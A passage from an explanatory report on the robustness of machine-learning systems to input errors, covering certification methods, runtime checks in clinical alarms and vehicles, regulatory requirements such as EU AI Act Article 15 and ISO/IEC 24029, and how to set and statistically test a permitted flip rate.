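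The method works with any model, including networks too large for a verifier, because it uses only the model's outputs. But R measures straight-line distance over all input values together. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and brightening each by just 0.0015, less than half the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, reaches the limit of 0.58. The guarantee therefore covers changes concentrated in a few pixels much better than changes across the whole image, such as those caused by a new scanner or a cloudy day.

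More noise gives a larger radius but hides details that the model needs. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who published this guarantee in 2019, certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet photographs. The method also has to run the model many times on each input. Even if 1,000 runs all agree, they show only that p is at least 0.993, at 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to about 2.5σ. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 1,000 runs in sequence take 10 seconds, which is too long for a car that has to brake.

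When the input is a few medical measurements, domain knowledge can make the radius meaningful. If the software first divides each value by its typical error, a radius of 3 covers potassium and lactate results that are each off by two typical errors, a combined distance of 2.8. It does not cover the damaged blood sample described earlier, whose potassium reading was too high by 1.0 mmol/L, or four typical errors.

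### Checks while the system is running

No training method covers every bad input, so many systems also check each case as it arrives. A range test rejects a potassium reading of 41 that should have been 4.1, but it misses errors that look ordinary, such as a dangerously low potassium that sample damage has raised to a normal 3.8. A consistency test compares several features. If potassium, lactate dehydrogenase and AST have all jumped since the patient's last blood test, the sample may be damaged, and the software can request a new one.

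Other checks examine the output. A laboratory could use repeated simulations like those of Pescatore and colleagues to find unstable results and retest those samples. In their study, this would have meant repeating 2.3% of the work.

A slope limit makes this kind of check much faster. In SMiLE, a positive score means "zero" and a negative score means "not zero", and no permitted attack can move the score by more than ε. If ε is 1, a score of 1.4 is safe and a score of 0.6 triggers a warning. Francobaldi and colleagues classified and checked 1,000 images in 0.03 seconds this way, while a more accurate competing method took 11.2 seconds because it had to analyse each image separately.

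These checks catch only unstable answers, so a model that ignores potassium passes them. To test for under-sensitivity, the software can raise a patient's potassium to 7 in a copy of the record and check that the score rises enough. This takes one extra model run per rule and would also detect a score that moves the wrong way.

When a check fails, the system can abstain and ask a person to decide. That works for a laboratory report, but people have limited time. The hypothetical ward alarm makes 720,000 decisions a day, so abstaining on 1% of them would send nurses 7,200 requests, or five a minute. In an insulin pump or a car, the person may have to act within minutes or seconds. Stopping the machine is not always safe either. A pump that shuts down cannot give too much insulin, but the patient's glucose may then rise dangerously.

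### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause of fragility | Remedies | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes to many inputs add up | Adversarial training, randomized smoothing, slope limits | Slower training or use; little protection against rotation or blur |
| One input has a steep slope | Repeat measurement, slope limit for that input | A real danger may no longer reach the threshold |
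| A ratio or difference magnifies errors | A better formula | Developers must retrain and retest the model |
| Rounding or a cut-off causes a jump | Unrounded values, abstaining near the cut-off | More cases for people to decide |
| Noise, blur or a different scanner | Training on realistic variations | Covers only the variations that someone thought of |
| The data suggest the wrong direction | Monotone model, rule penalty | The model may ignore the feature; the rule may be wrong |
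| Orientation or order should not matter | Built-in symmetry | Hides conditions that break the symmetry |
| Sensors fail together | A different type of sensor, consistency tests | Extra equipment; some causes remain shared |
| Damaged samples or missing values | Range and consistency tests, new sample | Delay; some errors look normal |
| Predictive patterns that people can't see | Adversarial training, removing the inputs concerned | Lower accuracy on ordinary cases |

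### When expert knowledge is wrong

Domain knowledge can help even when it is imperfect. *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) gave models approximate statements about which outputs to expect in which regions, then deliberately corrupted those statements. In 35 of 36 conditions, models with corrupted knowledge still beat models trained only on data. The most harmful corruption, shifting the expected outputs, worsened results by 19.4% on average at its highest level. But the shifts were random and independent, so they partly cancelled out. The experiment did not test errors that all go in the same direction, which may happen when experts learned from the same textbook.

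The bladder cancer rules may be an example of this. Abbas and colleagues took the expected directions from established risk tables, including one that predates long-term use of BCG, a treatment that stimulates the immune system in the bladder. The unconstrained model had learned a pattern that was present in their trial data, where the cancer returned in 45% of patients with the lowest stage, 28% of those with the next stage and 19% of those recorded as carcinoma in situ.

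Their most likely explanation is that patients with worse disease received stronger treatment. If so, a doctor who treated a patient less because of a low predicted risk would remove the reason the risk was low, and the constrained model would be safer. But they also cite evidence that, under long-term BCG, the number of tumours and earlier recurrences predict whether the cancer returns, while stage predicts whether it progresses or causes death. In that case, a higher stage is still more dangerous, but the assumption that it means more recurrence is out of date. The trial data cannot show which explanation is correct.

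Rules also tend to hold only under certain conditions. KnowSafe's planner uses a rule that glucose should rise by no more than 3 mg/dL in five minutes, which may suit a patient asleep at night. After a sugary meal, glucose can rise by that much in one minute, so an input check that reused this limit would reject correct readings just when the patient needed insulin.

Translating a correct rule into logic can also introduce an error. Bortolotti and colleagues describe their traffic rule as allowing a car to move forward when the light is green and the road is clear, but their formula requires it to. The formula forbids waiting at a clear green light, perhaps for an approaching ambulance, and permits driving through a red one. It is only an illustration, but it shows why the strict method needs a careful check of every rule. A wrong rule makes some correct answers impossible under that method,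 rather than biasing the model as it would in a penalty.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes reasoning shortcuts, in which a model satisfies a correct rule but misidentifies what the rule refers to. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and its network confuses the two. The car still stops every time, so checking its accuracy or whether it follows the rule does not reveal the confusion. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights when no pedestrian is in the way, the network can mistake a pedestrian for a red light and the ambulance can drive on. Proving that the ambulance always stops when its network reports a pedestrian would not prevent this. The engineers would have to test the pedestrian detector separately, on images that people have labelled.

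## What safety rules require and how to set a pass mark

An engineer who finds that laboratory error flips 2% of an alarm's decisions still has to judge whether 2% is acceptable. Laws and standards give little help. Many call for makers to test how disturbed inputs affect a system, but let the makers choose how often its decisions may change.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains the broadest binding rule. *Article 15*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers deliberate manipulation, including adversarial examples.

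Article 15 does not specify a test, a disturbance size or a permitted failure rate. It requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. It also allows makers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, so a system with a fragile model may comply if something else catches the model's errors. Makers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, under Article 13, the level of robustness they have tested. Buyers will therefore learn how the system performed on tests the maker chose.

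In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) draw on machine-learning research to examine how hard these provisions are to apply. They hope to help the people writing the detailed standards.

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates as amended this year. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage of patients and safety components of power grids, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors.

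### The missing European standard

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. They are voluntary, but authorities presume that a system that follows them complies with the law. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026. The others are still in development.

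The standard on robustness is at an early stage. A non-binding robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, refers to a planned standard that would cover both accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 the number meant for that standard belonged to one on transparency, and the list of major standards in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, contained no separate part on robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry at the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a new part on robustness, 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. The quality-management standard appeared more than three years after the Commission requested it, so makers may well have to comply before the robustness standard is ready.

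### ISO's draft for neural networks

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals directly with the robustness of neural networks. The first part, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is an overview, and the second covers formal verification. The third covers statistical tests and comes closest to a procedure for setting a pass mark. Under the full draft that ISO (2025) circulated for comment in December 2025, a maker has to:

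1. describe where the system will operate and which disturbances it is likely to meet;
2. set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing;
3. test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations;
4. repeat the assessment during use, at a frequency that reflects the risk.

The third step matters for systems like the emergency brake that failed only when fog affected both of its sensors. One permitted method measures the percentage of cases that fail, which is close to a flip rate. Another compares average performance with and without the disturbance, which can hide flips that offset each other.

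The draft contains no numerical limit. A maker can wait until development to set a threshold, after measuring the system's baseline performance. The maker still has to justify the threshold, but could pick one that the system already meets.

The draft is also better at detecting over-sensitivity than under-sensitivity. One of its examples tests a program that rates how positive a text is. After the tester adds a positive phrase, the program's confidence in a positive rating should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount. A program that ignores the text passes because its confidence never falls.

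### Medical devices, aircraft and cars

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical device makers have provided enough evidence. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices describes what to submit, including results for different patient groups. The guidance is not binding and has no general limit on flips. Under separate guidance, makers can get planned model updates approved in advance if they specify the tests and acceptance criteria. This is useful for input sensitivity because retraining a model can create new fragile inputs.

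In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency advised makers to verify that a trained model is stable across its whole operating range and robust in adverse conditions. In November 2025 it proposed more formal specifications. Here too, the applicant has to propose and defend the numbers.

Traditional safety standards for cars deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor. The National Academies describe ISO 21448 as an addition to these standards for systems that work as designed but meet situations they can't handle. A robotaxi that drives past a school bus with its stop arm out may have no broken part, so ISO 21448 suits that case better. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance specific to AI in road vehicles. Both documents leave the manufacturer to derive acceptance criteria from a hazard analysis.

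IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical failure limits for four safety integrity levels. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights at an intersection could need level 1, while an aircraft's electronic flight controls would need level 4. In continuous operation, the limit is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at level 1 and one per 100 million hours at level 4. But these limits apply to random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes development and checking methods, so it does not give a permitted flip rate either.

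| Text | Legal force | Tests of disturbed inputs | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | None specified | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Voluntary | Several methods | Maker sets it |
| FDA guidance | Not binding | Depend on the device | Maker proposes it |
| European aviation guidance | Not binding | Stability and adverse conditions | Applicant proposes it |
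| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Depend on the hazards | Maker sets it |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary | Not specific to machine learning | Hardware failures per hour |

### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current machine-learning components do not meet safety-critical standards. Training favours common cases over rare ones, and nobody can guarantee consistent performance under all operating conditions.

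Part of the problem is that a learned component has no written specification. Engineers write down what each component of ordinary software must do and then check that it does it. For a learned component, training examples replace that document, and they can never cover every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that an input halfway between two known cases should get an answer halfway between theirs. Activity cliffs and tenfold overdoses are exceptions, and experts have to point them out.

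The National Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in rain. Engineers then set an accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where errors do more harm. A separate team collects the test data, so that the test does not repeat the developers' oversights. Testers should also alter irrelevant inputs, such as the background of an image, to check that the model has not learned a shortcut, as one program did when it relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

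This approach prevents good results in common situations from hiding failures in rare ones, but it cannot cover situations that nobody has listed. A system can include a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but engineers can test it only on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of. The National Academies concede that nobody can check before deployment whether these test inputs resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet. A pass mark that a system meets before release is therefore provisional.

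### Healthcare research and the laboratory checklist

Medical research offers makers no standard test to copy. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found 274 publications that dealt with robustness in some form and broke them down into 526 combinations of medical specialty, data, model and type of robustness. Accidental changes to inputs were the most common type, with 142 combinations (27%).

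The review included only publications that addressed robustness, so the 27% is not a share of all medical AI studies. A publication could also count several times. The figure doesn't show whether the researchers used realistic changes, since the examples include both generic random noise and changes that plausibly occur in a clinic. Balendran and colleagues sorted the literature into eight types of robustness, including missing data, wrong labels and deliberate attacks. None of the eight is the ability to respond to a change that matters, which suggests that researchers rarely think of under-sensitivity as a robustness problem.

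Laboratory specialists have gone further in defining a realistic change. In *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine*, written for the profession's European federation, Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues ask researchers to report how much the results of each blood test used by a model vary because of the instrument, within one person and between people. They also ask how this variation influenced the model. Researchers who add simulated errors to the training data should state where the size of the errors came from and keep the altered records out of the final external test.

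Carobene and colleagues recommend using instrument variation to simulate the error in a single result, and within-person variation to simulate changes over time. The COVID-19 experiment by Campagner and colleagues used both at once, so its simulated results resembled those of people tested again later rather than those of the same samples measured twice. The checklist guides reporting but sets no pass mark, so a model can meet every item and still change its predictions too often.

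### Setting a pass mark for one feature

A team can set its own pass mark by filling in one table row for each feature before it tests the model. Li and Plebani similarly recommend stating the acceptable level of risk before development begins. The table shows the potassium row for the hypothetical ward alarm, set out vertically. The error sizes come from the laboratory figures for healthy people given earlier, and the other numbers are invented.

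| Item | Entry for potassium |
|---|---|
| Realistic error | Random error of 0.15 mmol/L (one standard deviation) when the laboratory repeats a test; bias of up to 0.05 mmol/L |
| Required response | Same decision after a repeat test; alarm if potassium rises from 4.5 to 7 |
| Harm if wrong | Missed alarm: possible cardiac arrest. False alarm: needless call |
| Permitted flip rate | Alarm lost: 0.1%. Alarm gained: 1% |
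| Fallback | New blood sample and a check by a nurse |

The permitted flip rate should follow from the harm:

permitted flip rate = tolerable harms per year / (cases per year × chance that a flip causes harm)

Suppose 2,000 patients a year need the alarm. If it fails to sound, staff notice the danger in time in 90% of cases, so a lost alarm has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. The hospital decides it can tolerate one such harm in five years, or 0.2 a year. The permitted rate of lost alarms is then 0.2 / (2,000 × 0.10) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

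The staff's time limits how many false alarms are acceptable. If the ward runs 500 potassium tests a day and nurses can handle five extra calls, at most about 1% of tests can set off a false alarm.

A better fallback allows a higher flip rate. If the laboratory also phones the ward about every very high potassium result, the chance of harm might drop from 10% to 2%, which would raise the permitted flip rate to 0.5%. The chance of harm is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Staff who have answered too many false alarms may react more slowly to a real emergency, so the two flip rates are not independent.

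The limit on tolerable harm also has to cover all the features together. If a hospital accepts 0.2 harms a year from potassium errors and the same from each of nine other features, it accepts two a year in total. It should set the total first, then divide it among the features, giving the largest shares to those whose errors are hardest to reduce.

The alarm's response to a potassium of 7 needs a separate test, because a model that ignores potassium would meet both flip limits.

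### How many tests are enough

A test that finds no flips does not prove that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the chance of seeing no flips is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model with a flip rate of 0.1% or more would therefore pass such a test at most about one time in 20. If a model has no flips in 3,000 tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its flip rate is below about 0.1%. For any large test with no flips, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate 95% limit.

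If the test does find flips, supporting the same limit takes more cases:

| Flips found | Tests needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

The smallest test run also often fails good models. A model with a true rate of 0.02%, well within the limit, would get through 3,000 tests without a flip only 55% of the time. With 7,750 tests and up to three flips allowed, the same model would pass 93% of the time. The team has to choose the plan in advance, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing one run by luck but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

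The hospital sees only 2,000 patients a year who need the alarm, so collecting 3,000 cases would take 18 months unless it pools records with other hospitals. Simulating 100 repeat tests for each of 30 patients also produces 3,000 results, but they are not independent because whether the alarm flips depends largely on how close a patient is to the threshold. If the alarm never flips for any of the 30 patients, the test supports only the claim that fewer than about 10% of patients are prone to flips. The artificial intensive-care patients derived mainly from five real records had the same weakness.

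The result also holds only for the conditions tested. If all 3,000 blood samples were intact, the test provides no evidence about damaged ones. If 150 of the patients were on dialysis and no flips occurred among them, the test supports only an upper limit of about 2% on the flip rate for that group, even though their potassium varies more than other people's. Under the National Academies' approach, each scenario would need its own test, and 20 scenarios with a limit of 0.1% each would require at least 60,000 cases.

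Testing alone becomes impractical for the strictest targets. To support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, the limit for the lowest IEC 61508 level, a system would have to run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars could do that in 300 hours each, but the result would apply only to the roads and weather they encountered. For the highest level, each car would need 300,000 hours. Engineers therefore need more than tests, such as formal proofs or a backup whose failures are unrelated to the model's.

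### For and against fixed limits

Regulators could avoid some of this work by setting one permitted flip rate for everyone. Buyers could then compare products, which is hard today because one maker may report a drop in accuracy and another the disagreement between repeat tests. Enforcement would also be easier. If the limit were 1%, an inspector who measured a flip rate of 3% would only need that measurement to show a violation, whereas under a rule that requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, the inspector has to argue that 3% is inappropriate.

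But a single number cannot suit both an alarm that asks for a second blood test and a pump that adjusts a drug dose. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that the relevant disturbances also differ between systems. They compare two neural networks that read medical images. Researchers tested the one for kidney cancer, which reads tissue slides, with six kinds of deliberate attack. The one for tuberculosis was trained on Chinese X-rays and tested on American ones. The comparison shows how much tests vary, but it doesn't show that each network needed only one kind of test, because tissue slides also differ between hospitals and someone could tamper with an X-ray.

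A fixed limit can also create false assurance, since makers may train their models on the kind of error the test uses, as Campagner and colleagues did with their COVID-19 models. A limit on flips alone would favor under-sensitive models, such as the digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues fooled by redrawing digits. Tamponi and colleagues add that benchmarks can become outdated within months, while standards take years to change.

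Vague rules have a similar weakness, because they leave makers free to choose easy tests. Tamponi and colleagues warn that this could lead to superficial compliance. They propose general standards that set shared terms and principles, supplemented by standards for each field that list the disturbances to test. They also propose a public collection of recommended methods, which would be updated more often than the standards.

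Medical laboratories already have a workable compromise in their formula for the largest desirable bias, which is the same for every blood test but gives each test its own limit. Regulators could likewise fix the confidence level, the way makers report results and the formula for the permitted flip rate, and let the rate itself depend on the harm. Makers would then have an incentive to underestimate the harm, so doctors, pilots or road-safety experts who do not work for them should estimate it. To discourage makers from training models for the test, an independent laboratory could keep the test cases secret and include both input changes that must alter the decision and others that must not.
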